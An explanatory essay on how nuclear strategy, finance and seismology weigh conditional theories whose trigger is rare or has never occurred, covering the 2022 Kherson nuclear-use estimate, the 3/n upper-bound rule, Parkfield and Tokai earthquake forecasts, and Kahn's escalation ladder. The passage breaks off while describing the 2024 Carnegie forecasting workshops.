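# How nuclear strategy, finance and seismology judge theories whose trigger is rare or has never come, and what this implies for untested claims about AI

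## What it means for a theory to be untriggered

Many theories predict what will follow if an event happens, without predicting whether it will happen. Nuclear strategists argue over what states would do after the first nuclear detonation in a war, bank supervisors calculate what lenders would lose in a slump, and seismologists estimate what may follow a large earthquake. Claims about advanced AI often take the same form, such as the claim that progress would speed up if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers unaided. When the triggering event is rare or has never happened, experience neither confirms nor refutes the theory, but governments and banks still have to decide how far to act on it.

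In the autumn of 2022 the US government had to make such a decision. Russian troops held the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson, with the Dnipro River at their backs, and Ukrainian forces were closing in. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that US intelligence saw a 50 percent chance that President Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller weapons meant for the battlefield) if Ukrainian forces encircled the Russian troops there. ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* dates the assessment to late September and puts the number of troops at risk at 30,000. An unnamed US official confirmed to ABC that intelligence reports at the time pointed to a growing danger of nuclear use, but the story does not say that the official confirmed the 50 percent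 figure.

Russia ordered a withdrawal on 9 November, and its troops were never encircled. The top US general thought that 20,000 to 30,000 troops had to cross the river and that this might take days or weeks, according to *Russia says it has completed Kherson withdrawal*. They finished crossing less than 48 hours after the announcement, Michigan Public reported in *Ukrainian troops enter Kherson city after Russia retreats* (2022). No nuclear weapon was used, but without an encirclement, this did not show whether 50 percent had been a good estimate.

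The estimate is an example of a *conditional theory*, which says what will follow if a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs, without saying that it will occur. A conditional theory is *untriggered* as long as its trigger has not occurred, which leaves its central claim untested. A claim is *refuted* if the trigger occurred and the predicted result did not, or if the claim set a date and the date passed without the predicted result. The Bulwark's *We Don't Know Anything About Nuclear War* describes analysts of the mid-1970s who predicted a nuclear war by the end of the century. Their prediction was refuted when the century ended without one. The Kherson estimate could not be refuted this way because it named a condition and no date.

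Finance routinely produces conditional theories. A stress test calculates what a bank or financial system would lose under a stated bad scenario, and most such scenarios never happen. In seismology, the Japanese government's earthquake advisories have the same structure. After a large earthquake, the government warns that an even larger one is more likely than usual.

### Which trigger, exactly?

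Whether a theory is untriggered depends on how its trigger is worded, and published accounts of the Kherson estimate word it differently. Hennigan (2024), in the *New York Times*, says Russia would launch a nuclear strike if Ukrainian forces breached its defence of Crimea. Sanger's *Biden's Armageddon Moment* describes a CIA warning about one scenario only, where the likelihood might rise to 50 percent or higher if Ukrainian forces destroyed the Russian lines and looked ready to try for Crimea. 112.ua's *Russia prepared to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine in 2022*, relaying another *New York Times* account, gives the condition as a collapse of the Russian defence. On Woodward's wording and on Hennigan's, the trigger clearly did not occur. On 112.ua's, somebody could argue that the loss of Kherson was a collapse and that the absence of a nuclear strike therefore counts against the estimate,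 although a withdrawal across a river in two days is hard to call a collapse.

Other accounts drop the condition altogether. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) gives 50 percent as the unconditional risk of Russian nuclear use that autumn. The political scientist Janice Stein does the same in *How impossible is the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine?* (2024), and draws the lesson that Putin did not break the taboo on nuclear use even when his forces were retreating. The lesson is fair, but it is about a different conditional theory, that Russia will use a nuclear weapon if its troops have to retreat. That theory's trigger occurred, and the result did not follow. The reported estimate was about troops who could no longer retreat, and its trigger never occurred because the troops did retreat.

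### Two factors in one forecast

The probability of a result splits into the part that runs through the trigger and the part that does not:

P(result) = P(trigger) × P(result | trigger) + P(no trigger) × P(result | no trigger)

P(result | trigger) is a *conditional probability*, the probability of the result given that the trigger has occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster named Ruth gives the encirclement a 20 percent chance, nuclear use after an encirclement 50 percent, and nuclear use without one 1 percent. Her overall probability of nuclear use is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 10.8 percent. Karl gives the encirclement a 50 percent chance and nuclear use after it 20 percent, and agrees with Ruth on the rest. His overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 10.5 percent. Someone who saw only the overall probabilities would think Ruth and Karl agree, although they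 differ on both how likely the encirclement is and how likely nuclear use would be after it.

Then there is no encirclement and no strike, so Ruth made the better forecast of the trigger. Her 50 percent estimate that a strike would follow an encirclement may still have been far too high, but nothing that happened in November could show whether it was. The opposite also happens. In 2005 some analysts estimated fairly accurately the mortgage losses that a fall in house prices would cause, but gave the fall itself very little chance.

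The split also changes how to interpret the Kherson numbers. Woodward, in *Excerpts From 'War'*, presents one rising series, from about 5 percent to 10 percent to a "coin flip". In the version that 112.ua relays, 5 to 10 percent was the general likelihood of Russian nuclear use, and 50 percent applied only if the defence collapsed. If that version is right, much of the apparent jump is a switch from P(result) to P(result | trigger). An overall risk near 10 percent is consistent with a conditional risk of 50 percent, as Ruth's figures show.

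Forecasting platforms have had to build this distinction into their scoring. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which people forecast the same outcome twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it does not. One early pair asked whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion in market value. The crowd gave 56 percent if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5 percent market share and 44 percent if it did not. Metaculus points out that two forecasters can agree about Bing and about Alphabet but disagree about the link between them. The platform scores only the branch whose condition is met. Another early pair asked who would win the 2024 presidential election if the United States defaulted on its debt before 2024. The United States did not default, so Metaculus did not score the forecasts on that branch.

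### What a quiet period can test

The same point holds for *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, a person should respond to evidence by multiplying their credence in each theory by the probability that theory gave to what happened, then rescaling the credences so that they again add up to 1.

Suppose two rival theories each have a credence of 50 percent. Both give the trigger the same chance of occurring in a given year, say 20 percent, and they differ only on what would follow it. Both therefore give an 80 percent chance to a year without the trigger. If such a year passes, multiplying each credence by 80 percent and rescaling returns both to 50 percent. Ten more years without the trigger would not change this, provided both theories still gave it the same chance.

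Now let the first theory also say that the trigger has a 50 percent chance of occurring by a certain date, while its rival says 10 percent. The date passes quietly. The first theory gave this outcome a probability of 0.5 and the rival gave it 0.9, so the new credence in the first is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36

The first theory has dropped from 50 to about 36 percent, entirely because of its claim about the trigger. If there are only two theories, its claim about the consequence should lose credence too, because no theory combines the same consequence with a rarer trigger. But suppose we consider all four combinations of a likely or unlikely trigger and a grave or mild consequence, and start each at 25 percent. The quiet period then lowers credence in a likely trigger from 50 to about 36 percent and leaves credence in a grave consequence at exactly 50. Credence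 in a grave consequence should fall only if there is some reason to think the two claims tend to be true together. Eight decades without nuclear use in war can put a bound on how often it happens, but they provide very little evidence about what would follow.

A single occurrence of the trigger would have provided more evidence. Suppose the chance of nuclear use after an encirclement is 50 percent under one theory and 10 percent under its rival, and the two theories start out equally likely. One encirclement without nuclear use would lower the first theory's probability from 50 to 36 percent, while one with nuclear use would raise it to 83 percent. Neither outcome would strictly refute the first theory, because its estimate of 50 percent allows for both.

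Even an encirclement in November would have been an unclear test. ABC News reports that President Joe Biden reacted to the assessment by having his national security adviser warn Moscow and by sending Putin his own message about "catastrophic consequences". An encirclement would have shown what Putin did after those warnings. The September estimate may have described how he would act before receiving them.

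### Why a false "if" earns no credit

On one reading of "if" in elementary logic, an untriggered theory is true. This reading, the *material conditional*, counts "if A, then B" as false when A is true and B is false, and as true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) sets out a decent argument for it. Someone who knows only that at least one of two balls in a bag is red can conclude that if the first is not red, the second is. Ruling out the case where A is true and B is false therefore seems to be all that the "if" requires.

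This reading is useless for grading forecasts. Because there was no encirclement, both "if Ukraine encircles the troops, Russia will use a nuclear weapon" and "if Ukraine encircles the troops, Russia will not use a nuclear weapon" count as true. Assigning probabilities does not help. On Ruth's figures, the chance of an encirclement followed by nuclear use is 10 percent, and so is the chance of an encirclement without it. Each conditional is false in only one of those cases, so each gets a probability of 90 percent. The less likely a trigger is, the more probable this reading makes every theory about it. In a political example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person doubts that the Republicans will win and also rejects the claim that they will double income tax if they do. This reading implies that she contradicts herself. She does not, because she is rejecting a high value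 of P(result | trigger), which is the quantity to grade.

The material conditional still has defenders. Gheorghiu (2026), in *In Defence of the Material Conditional*, argues that it captures lawlike statements of the form "B whenever A", such as "if the barometer needle falls, there will be a storm". On a day when the needle is steady, the statement remains true because it follows from a theory of air pressure and weather. This may well be right about barometers, but it doesn't justify crediting a forecast whose trigger never came. On Gheorghiu's account, the background theory makes the statement true, not the steady needle, and in meteorology that theory rests on many observations of falling needles. The Kherson estimate has no comparable record of encircled armies backed by nuclear weapons to support it.

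An untriggered theory can still have support. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man warns a companion that she will get hurt if she goes into a building. She stays outside and the roof comes down, so the warning was obviously sound. Evidence about the mechanism, such as the state of the roof or whether a wire is live, can bear on a conditional claim even if its trigger never occurs. Putin's intentions are much harder to inspect than a roof or a wire, and *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reported that US officials disagreed about what their own intelligence meant.

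### Never, a few times, or often in small forms

How much evidence of this indirect kind there is depends a good deal on the history of the trigger.

Some triggers have never occurred, and Stein holds that their likelihood cannot be estimated because a valid estimate needs enough cases to form a distribution. That is too strict if a probability expresses a degree of belief, and her own article judges which paths to nuclear use are compelling. The Carnegie Endowment makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer, which is that forecasters normally calibrate themselves against outcomes and here have almost none. The lack of outcomes also makes it hard to rule out competing explanations. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, reviewed the main theories of why states refrain from nuclear use and found that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can to some degree account for Russia's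 restraint that autumn. People do not become correspondingly less confident when evidence is scarce. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, cites a survey of almost 1,900 national security officials who were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they called a statement certain.

Other triggers have occurred a few times, but the next case may not resemble the earlier ones. States have used nuclear weapons in one war, in 1945, against a country that did not know such weapons existed and so could not have yielded to the threat of them beforehand. The Carnegie Endowment therefore doubts that we can learn much about the present from that case. The Bulwark, writing early in the Ukraine war, counted two conflicts between nuclear-armed states, in 1969 and 1999, both minor border disputes. Nationwide falls in American house prices were about as rare before 2007.

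Seismology is different because, although great earthquakes are rare, instruments record thousands of small ones every year. A seismologist can therefore run a *prospective test*, fixing a forecast before the data used to judge it exist, and have an answer within months. Such tests don't settle the *extrapolation*, the step of applying a relation measured among small earthquakes to sizes at which nobody has measured it.

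## What a long record without the event can show

As of 2026, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. Dividing zero uses by 81 years gives an estimated yearly risk of zero, which few people would want to plan on. Engineers have the same problem with parts that have never failed. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Quigley and Revie, who consider an estimate of zero inadequate for anyone averse to risk. A more useful question is how high the yearly risk could have been without making 81 years of non-use surprising.

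Medicine has a simple rule for this. Suppose a surgeon has done n operations and never seen a certain complication. If the chance of it is p each time, the probability of n operations in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its probability per trial, p, is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for n above 30. Applied to 81 years without nuclear use, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/81, or about 3.7 percent, on the yearly risk.

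The 3.7 percent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. A yearly risk that high would produce 81 quiet years about one time in twenty. A risk of 1 percent would do so 44 percent of the time, and a risk of 0.01 percent 99 percent of the time, so 81 quiet years are only a little more than twice as likely at 0.01 percent as at 1 percent. The difference between those two risks matters a great deal. Hellman points out in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that at 1 percent a year, a child born today would have worse than even odds of living through their expected 85 years without a nuclear war. To bring the upper limit down to 1 percent by waiting alone, the world would have to stay quiet until 2245.

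### Are the years alike?

The calculation assumes that every year was equally dangerous, which is false. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, only 0.13 percent of the 66 years from 1955, probably held more than 10 percent of the total risk in that period. The limit still holds for the average risk in the past, even if the risk differed from year to year. The probability of a quiet record is then the product of each year's probability of staying quiet. For that product to stay above 5 percent, the yearly risks can add up to no more than about 3, so their average over 81 years is still at most 3.7 percent.

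Uneven risk matters for the future because the next ten years may or may not include a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. Hellman uses a constant rate anyway, reasoning that nobody knows when the dangerous periods will come.

The years are also not independent. After 1962 Washington and Moscow gradually developed tacit rules for their rivalry and signed arms control agreements, so some of the later quiet years resulted from the earlier scare. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion broke rules that had governed the relationship for five decades. A reader who accepts this might count only the years since the invasion as similar to the present. That leaves four full years, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53 percent a year. Most of the apparent precision of the 3.7 percent figure comes from the judgement that years such as 1975 and 2026 are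 alike.

When events are more common, researchers can check whether their rate has been constant. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars fitted a constant rate. The record is too short to establish the change that many people see after the Second World War. Clauset counted ten large wars (those with at least 26,625 battle deaths) from 1914 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. But when he simulated histories in which the underlying process never changed, 62 percent contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the post-war one. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years after 2003 to be statistically distinguishable from luck.

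*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about the largest conflicts. It estimates an average wait of 136 years between wars with at least 10 million casualties. At that rate, seventy years without one would happen about 60 percent of the time. The world may still have become more peaceful, since Clauset's result rules out only a dramatic change. But several decades without a major war are weak evidence of a lower risk, even with dozens of earlier wars for comparison.

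The limit applies only to how often nuclear use happens. Let q be the probability that a single detonation leads to all-out nuclear war. The probability of 81 years without nuclear use is (1 − p)⁸¹, which does not depend on q, so the record provides no direct evidence about what would follow a first use.

### Counting crises instead of years

Most years since 1945 offered no serious occasion for nuclear use, so it may be better to count the occasions. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, counts three: the Cuban missile crisis, the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when Israel reportedly armed eight aircraft with nuclear weapons, and the Kargil War of 1999. If each crisis had a 10 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, all three would end without one about 73 percent of the time. If the chance were 20 percent, that would happen about half the time. The exact formula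 gives a 95 percent upper limit of 63 percent on the chance per crisis.

Three crises in roughly 60 years is one every 20 years. If each crisis carries a 20 percent risk of nuclear war, that means one war a century on average. Steward concludes that the data cannot meaningfully distinguish this rate from one war in 10,000 years.

The limit also depends on what counts as a crisis. With the five cases described below, it falls to 45 percent. Researchers have listed 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Counting all of them lowers the limit to 5 percent, but experts disagree about how close many of them came. A low limit based on many minor incidents applies only to the risk that a minor incident leads to war, so it is of little use to a leader facing something like the Cuban missile crisis.

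In 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. He chose a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. According to Hellman, the Americans did not know at the time that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, or that the submarines US destroyers attacked carried nuclear torpedoes. According to an account that emerged in 2002, one submarine captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of it.

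In *Casting the atomic canon*, Egeland, Fraise and Taha (2021) complain that nuclear strategists have paid too little attention to luck in episodes such as the Cuban missile crisis. They quote the argument that if the crisis had led to war, historians would have found a chain of causes that made war inevitable. Participants' memories don't settle how much luck mattered. Two decades later, General Maxwell Taylor claimed he had never heard a colleague express fear of nuclear escalation, which contradicts the official records of the meetings.

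Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. That summer a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. China prepared for war and moved leaders out of Beijing, but the two governments opened border talks in October.

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces seized heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought to retake them without sending its army across the line, and Pakistan withdrew. Whether this was technically a war depends on about 100 battlefield deaths, and Steward shows that the answer reverses the result of a statistical study by Bell and Miller. If Kargil is left out, pairs of states without nuclear weapons are about 1.6 times as likely to go to war as pairs in which both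 states have them, but if it is counted, they are about half as likely. Both estimates have very wide uncertainty ranges. An earlier study by Rauchhaus, which Steward considers mathematically dubious, put the non-nuclear pairs at between 893,000 and 8.5 million times as likely. Part of the problem is that ordinary regression breaks down when one group has no events.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies increased their military aid in steps. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* traces these steps from portable anti-tank missiles to rocket artillery, air defence systems and tanks, then to British missiles that could reach Crimea and a promise of F-16 fighters in May 2023. After each step, officials waited, saw no Russian attack on NATO and no nuclear use, and took the next one. This is evidence against the claim that Russia would answer any of those particular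 deliveries with nuclear weapons. But the article warns that leaders can overlearn from such successes, because a small step may cross a threshold that nobody can see. Those deliveries also did not test the most dangerous condition, a Russian army on the brink of collapse.

In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir, India struck targets inside Pakistan. Four days of missile, drone and air attacks followed, including Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases, before a ceasefire on 10 May. The crisis counted against the idea that any large Indian attack on Pakistan would bring a nuclear response. In a 2015 talk, Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who had run the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, described a narrower scenario in which India invades with eight or nine armoured brigades and Pakistan needs short-range nuclear weapons to stop them. The 2025 crisis did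 not test that scenario, because no armoured brigades crossed the border.

These five cases are too different to treat as repeated trials of the same process. Hellman suggests looking at how far each one went. He compares them to the record of the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accidents before July 2000. Then a tyre burst on debris, pieces of the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures pierced a tank. Someone who studied those partial failures could have seen the danger before any Concorde crashed.

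The comparison works well for the early steps, but the later ones are harder to estimate. An engineer can use data from other aircraft to judge how often leaking fuel ignites, while Hellman has to give the nuclear torpedo a 25 percent chance of being launched mainly because one of the two officers in the story wanted to use it.

### Do the crises count against the scenarios?

War planners often start their scenarios after a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, since they want to know what to do next. Critics of this habit argue that the quiet record is most informative about exactly the step the planners skip. The United States lost in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and Thomas Schelling, who ran war games on Berlin in 1961, found it hard even to invent a believable path to nuclear war. If leaders have repeatedly accepted failure instead, a scenario needs to explain why this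 one would not. The critics ask four questions of it:

1. What political goal would nuclear use achieve, and why would it work better than other means?
2. What extreme change in circumstances would overturn the long-standing policy of non-use?
3. Who has the authority to give the order, and at what point would they decide to give it?
4. What do the decision-makers expect international politics to look like afterwards?

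Their main case is the Soviet first strike, one of the two scenarios that dominated American planning in the Cold War. In it, the Soviet Union destroys US land-based missiles, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, then threatens to attack American cities unless Washington agrees to a ceasefire. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird used the scenario to argue for a missile defence system, and others, including the former Pentagon official Paul Nitze, used it to argue for the new MX missile.

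Most opponents attacked the theory on technical grounds. Less than 20 percent of the American warheads that could reach the Soviet Union were on land-based missiles, so thousands of others would survive. Supporters replied that Soviet civil defence could keep the losses from retaliation tolerable. Opponents answered that evacuating the cities would take days and give away the surprise. The argument could go on indefinitely.

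The scenario does much worse on the four political questions. Its supporters named few goals, and those were vague, such as getting the United States out of Europe. They did not explain how killing millions of Americans would achieve this. They identified no change in circumstances that would make Soviet leaders take the risk, said almost nothing about how those leaders would decide, and left out the terms of the ceasefire the attack was supposed to secure.

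In the late 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter named two conditions under which a surprise attack might look like the smaller risk to Moscow: disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, or the loss of key satellite states with revolt spreading to Russia itself. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had withdrawn from Afghanistan, lost its allies in eastern Europe and dissolved, without launching a nuclear strike. This does not strictly refute Wohlstetter, who only said "might", but few claims about nuclear use have come so close to a real test.

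Herman Kahn, the strategist who devised the *escalation ladder* (a series of increasingly severe steps in a conflict, up to all-out nuclear war), answered arguments of this kind by pointing to the First World War. When he asked colleagues to write a scenario for its outbreak, the result seemed too implausible to take seriously. Since the war did happen, he reasoned, people should not dismiss remote scenarios.

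Critics answer that policy has to rest on how states have actually behaved, and that a scenario that departs from this needs to introduce something new to explain why. They add that anyone who assumes an irrational enemy must also explain why a particular new weapon would deter him. This second answer is strong, because planners used the first-strike scenario to justify buying particular weapons. The first does not fully address Kahn's point. If there are a hundred separate paths to nuclear war, each with a 0.1 percent chance, a critic could reasonably dismiss every one of them, but the chance that at least one occurs would still be almost 10 percent. Comparing scenarios with how states have behaved is therefore a better way to judge a given scenario than to estimate the total risk.

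### What seismologists get from silence

Seismologists can often learn more from a quiet period, because they know how often earthquakes struck before it. Near Parkfield, a small town on California's San Andreas fault, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 the seismologists William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast the next one for about 1988, and the US Geological Survey gave it a 95 percent chance of happening before 1993.

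The window closed in 1993 without the earthquake. Under the forecast, this had a 5 percent probability. That is also the threshold in the 3/n rule, but reaching it here took eight quiet years instead of 81. Bakun and Lindh had been too confident about the timing. The five earlier gaps ranged from 12 to 32 years, and they had obtained their narrow window by treating the 1934 earthquake as an early exception to a regular schedule.

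The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, later than forecast, and the rest of the theory could then be tested. The forecast was partly right about what the earthquake would look like. The magnitude was 6.0 and the fault broke along roughly the expected stretch, but the rupture started at the opposite end from those of 1934 and 1966, and there was no foreshock like the ones that had preceded both.

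Japan spent much longer waiting for an earthquake in the Tokai region, southwest of Tokyo. In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi pointed out that the plate boundary there had not broken since 1854, although great earthquakes had broken the neighbouring sections in 1944 and 1946. He warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could come at any time. A 1978 law set up a warning system based on the theory that the boundary would begin to slip slowly beforehand and that instruments would detect this slip.

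"At any time" sets no deadline, so the decades that followed could not refute the warning. They also did not make it less believable to seismologists who think that strain builds up until a fault breaks, since on that view a longer wait means more strain. The theory about slow slip also went untested at Tokai. Doubts about it came from other places. Dense instruments at Parkfield recorded no clear warning sign before the 2004 earthquake, and scientists recognised no warning in time before the magnitude 9 earthquake in northeastern Japan in 2011. In 2017, although the Tokai earthquake had still not come, the government accepted that nobody could predict it with the certainty the system required. It replaced the Tokai warnings with the kind of advisory described earlier, covering the much longer Nankai Trough.

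Written records of earthquakes go back only a few centuries in most places, but some boulders have stood for much longer. In the 1990s the seismologist James Brune began using precariously balanced boulders to check estimates of past shaking. Researchers measure how hard the ground would have to shake to topple a boulder, then date its surfaces to find out how long it has stood there. If it has stood for 10,000 years, the upper limit on the rate of such shaking under the 3/n rule is 0.03 percent a year, or about once in 3,300 years.

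If trenches dug across an active fault show that it has ruptured many times while a balanced boulder stood nearby, the trigger has occurred repeatedly, and the boulder is evidence of how strongly the ground shakes when the fault ruptures. Brune found such boulders within about 15 kilometres of the San Andreas fault, where some models implied shaking strong enough to knock them over. Anna Rood and colleagues reported in 2020 that using balanced rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California lowered the estimate of the strongest shaking there in 10,000 years by about a quarter and cut its uncertainty roughly in half.

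The method has weak points. A boulder may have become precarious more recently than its surfaces suggest, and researchers mostly study boulders that are still standing, since fallen ones are hard to identify. A single survivor, which may just have been lucky, is therefore much weaker evidence than a group of boulders with similar ages.

California's main faults present the opposite puzzle, because they have gone longer than expected without a large earthquake. Between 1800 and 1918, eight large earthquakes broke the ground surface along the San Andreas, San Jacinto and Hayward faults, about one every 15 years. There were none in the following century. Large earthquakes such as Landers in 1992 and Ridgecrest in 2019 were on other faults. At a constant rate of one every 15 years, the probability of a century without any would be about 0.1 percent. In 2019, Glenn Biasi and Katherine Scharer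 of the US Geological Survey calculated the probability more carefully, using about a thousand years of evidence from trenches, and got about 0.3 percent.

Chance is still a possible explanation at those odds, but not an attractive one. The seismologist David Jackson has suggested that geologists may have counted too many past earthquakes, for instance by mistaking the effects of floods for ruptures, which would make the normal rate look higher than it is. Biasi and Scharer allowed for such mistakes and still found the gap very unlikely. They think it more promising to look for a physical link between the faults, such as a burst of earthquakes that released much of the strain by 1918 and left a long lull. If that is right, the quiet century is a poor guide to the next one, which could look more like the century before 1918. Forecasts that treat the faults as independent would then underestimate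 the chance of several large earthquakes within a few decades.

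## Expert estimates for each step of nuclear escalation

No crisis has ever grown into a nuclear war, so estimates of the probability of one have to rely on people's judgement. Researchers often ask about one step at a time, such as whether a clash will become a war, whether someone will use a nuclear weapon in it, and how the other side will respond. The best-known list of steps is the escalation ladder that Herman Kahn published in *On Escalation* in 1965.

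### Where first use falls on Kahn's ladder

*Rethinking the unthinkable* (Hanska, 2020) reproduces all 44 rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder. Kahn sorted them into seven groups, with a threshold between each group and the next.

| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Examples | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
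| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force, mobilisation | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Limited strikes on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Large strikes on the enemy's forces | City targeting |
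| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Trading cities, "spasm" war | None |

*First use*, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon against an adversary in a conflict, is hard to place on this ladder. The historian Lawrence Freedman told the magazine Prospect that it comes at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War", which leaves almost thirty further ways of using nuclear weapons. But Kahn drew his "no nuclear use" threshold above rung 20, and deliberate nuclear warfare starts at rung 21. Rung 15 falls below the threshold because, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) points out, by "barely nuclear" Kahn meant accidental or unauthorised use, which he presumed both sides would accept as an accident or a limited episode. Hanska adds that rung 18, a spectacular show of force, might be a nuclear explosion that harms nobody.

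If one expert imagines an accident at rung 15 and another imagines a strike on an army at rung 23, they could therefore give very different answers about what follows first use, even if they agree about both scenarios.

Kahn attached no probabilities to the ladder and did not offer it as a forecast. In a collection of his remarks by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, he describes many paths between a low-level crisis and all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He also concedes that nobody really knows how likely things are to go wrong.

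### Would leaders keep control afterwards?

Early strategists expected a nuclear war to begin with a huge attack. In 1946 Bernard Brodie, one of the first Americans to write about nuclear strategy, thought no country would be stupid enough to invite retaliation by using only a few bombs. He expected the opening attack to use hundreds of bombs, and more likely thousands.

Brodie later changed his mind. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965), he argued that using tactical nuclear weapons was at least as likely to check the fighting as to spread it. By then both sides had hidden, hardened or made mobile much of their nuclear force, so neither could count on destroying the other's on the ground. That removed the main reason to rush into an all-out strike. Brodie also thought leaders were less likely to reach automatically for a weapon they feared. He complained that people who expected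 nuclear use to set off uncontrolled escalation relied entirely on intuition. His own evidence was Soviet caution over Berlin and Cuba, but nobody used a nuclear weapon in those crises.

Kahn moved in the same direction. According to Prospect, he wrote in 1960 as though leaders probably could not control escalation, but the Cuban missile crisis suggested that they could manage a confrontation step by step. By 1965 he expected them to be extremely cautious after a first nuclear exchange. He thought they were more likely to lose control at the second, third or later use, because each use would weaken the barrier against the next. Testing that claim would take at least two nuclear uses.

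Thomas Schelling thought a government could put pressure on an adversary by deliberately creating a risk of war that it does not completely control. The adversary may back down to escape that risk. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and compared the two sides to people roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Neither knows exactly where they will slip, so one can frighten the other by taking a few more steps down. On this view, leaders may raise the probability of all-out war on purpose, but they cannot know exactly by how much.

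Critics of the ladder doubt that leaders could stop partway up. Kevin Tebbit, once the top civil servant at Britain's Ministry of Defence, recalled in Prospect that he and his colleagues mocked it as "99 steps to Armageddon". Britain and France did not have the range of weapons to climb it, and the idea assumed an opponent who reasoned in much the same way. Britain planned instead to use a shorter-range nuclear weapon to warn the enemy that strategic strikes would follow unless it stopped. The historian Beatrice Heuser doubts that the enemy would read such a warning correctly, since Cold War governments often misread each other. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that theories like Kahn's depend on rational choice, which might be scarce after the first nuclear strike. Ekmektsioglou (2024) notes in *We Don’t Know as Much About Nuclear Strategy as We Think* that nobody has proof that limited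 strikes would stay limited, and says that a yearly American wargame always ends in full-scale escalation.

Both sides of this dispute expect leaders to be terrified. Kahn and Brodie thought terror would slow leaders down, while their critics fear that leaders with poor information and a few minutes to decide would fire before they lost the chance. In the crises since 1945, frightened leaders have mostly slowed down. But waiting is easier when no nuclear weapon has gone off, and a leader who has just seen one explode may believe the next will destroy the forces he is holding back.

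### The Carnegie workshops

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment tried to quantify these disagreements. Its researchers held three one-day workshops, each on a crisis between the United States and a different country: North Korea, Russia or China. Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear policy experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Thirty-six people completed the exercise. One attended two workshops and another attended all three, so there were 39 sets of answers.

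The researchers wrote four one-page scenarios for each pair of states, all set in 2029 and beginning with 25 deaths. In one, Washington announces that it will station nuclear warheads in South Korea. North Korea later fires at aircraft in a joint exercise, and the allies destroy the missile battery responsible, killing 12 soldiers. North Korean missiles then kill eight South Koreans and five Americans at an air base.

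Participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb through six thresholds:

0. The opening scenario
1. A hundred additional deaths
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
4. The United States uses a nuclear weapon
5. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state

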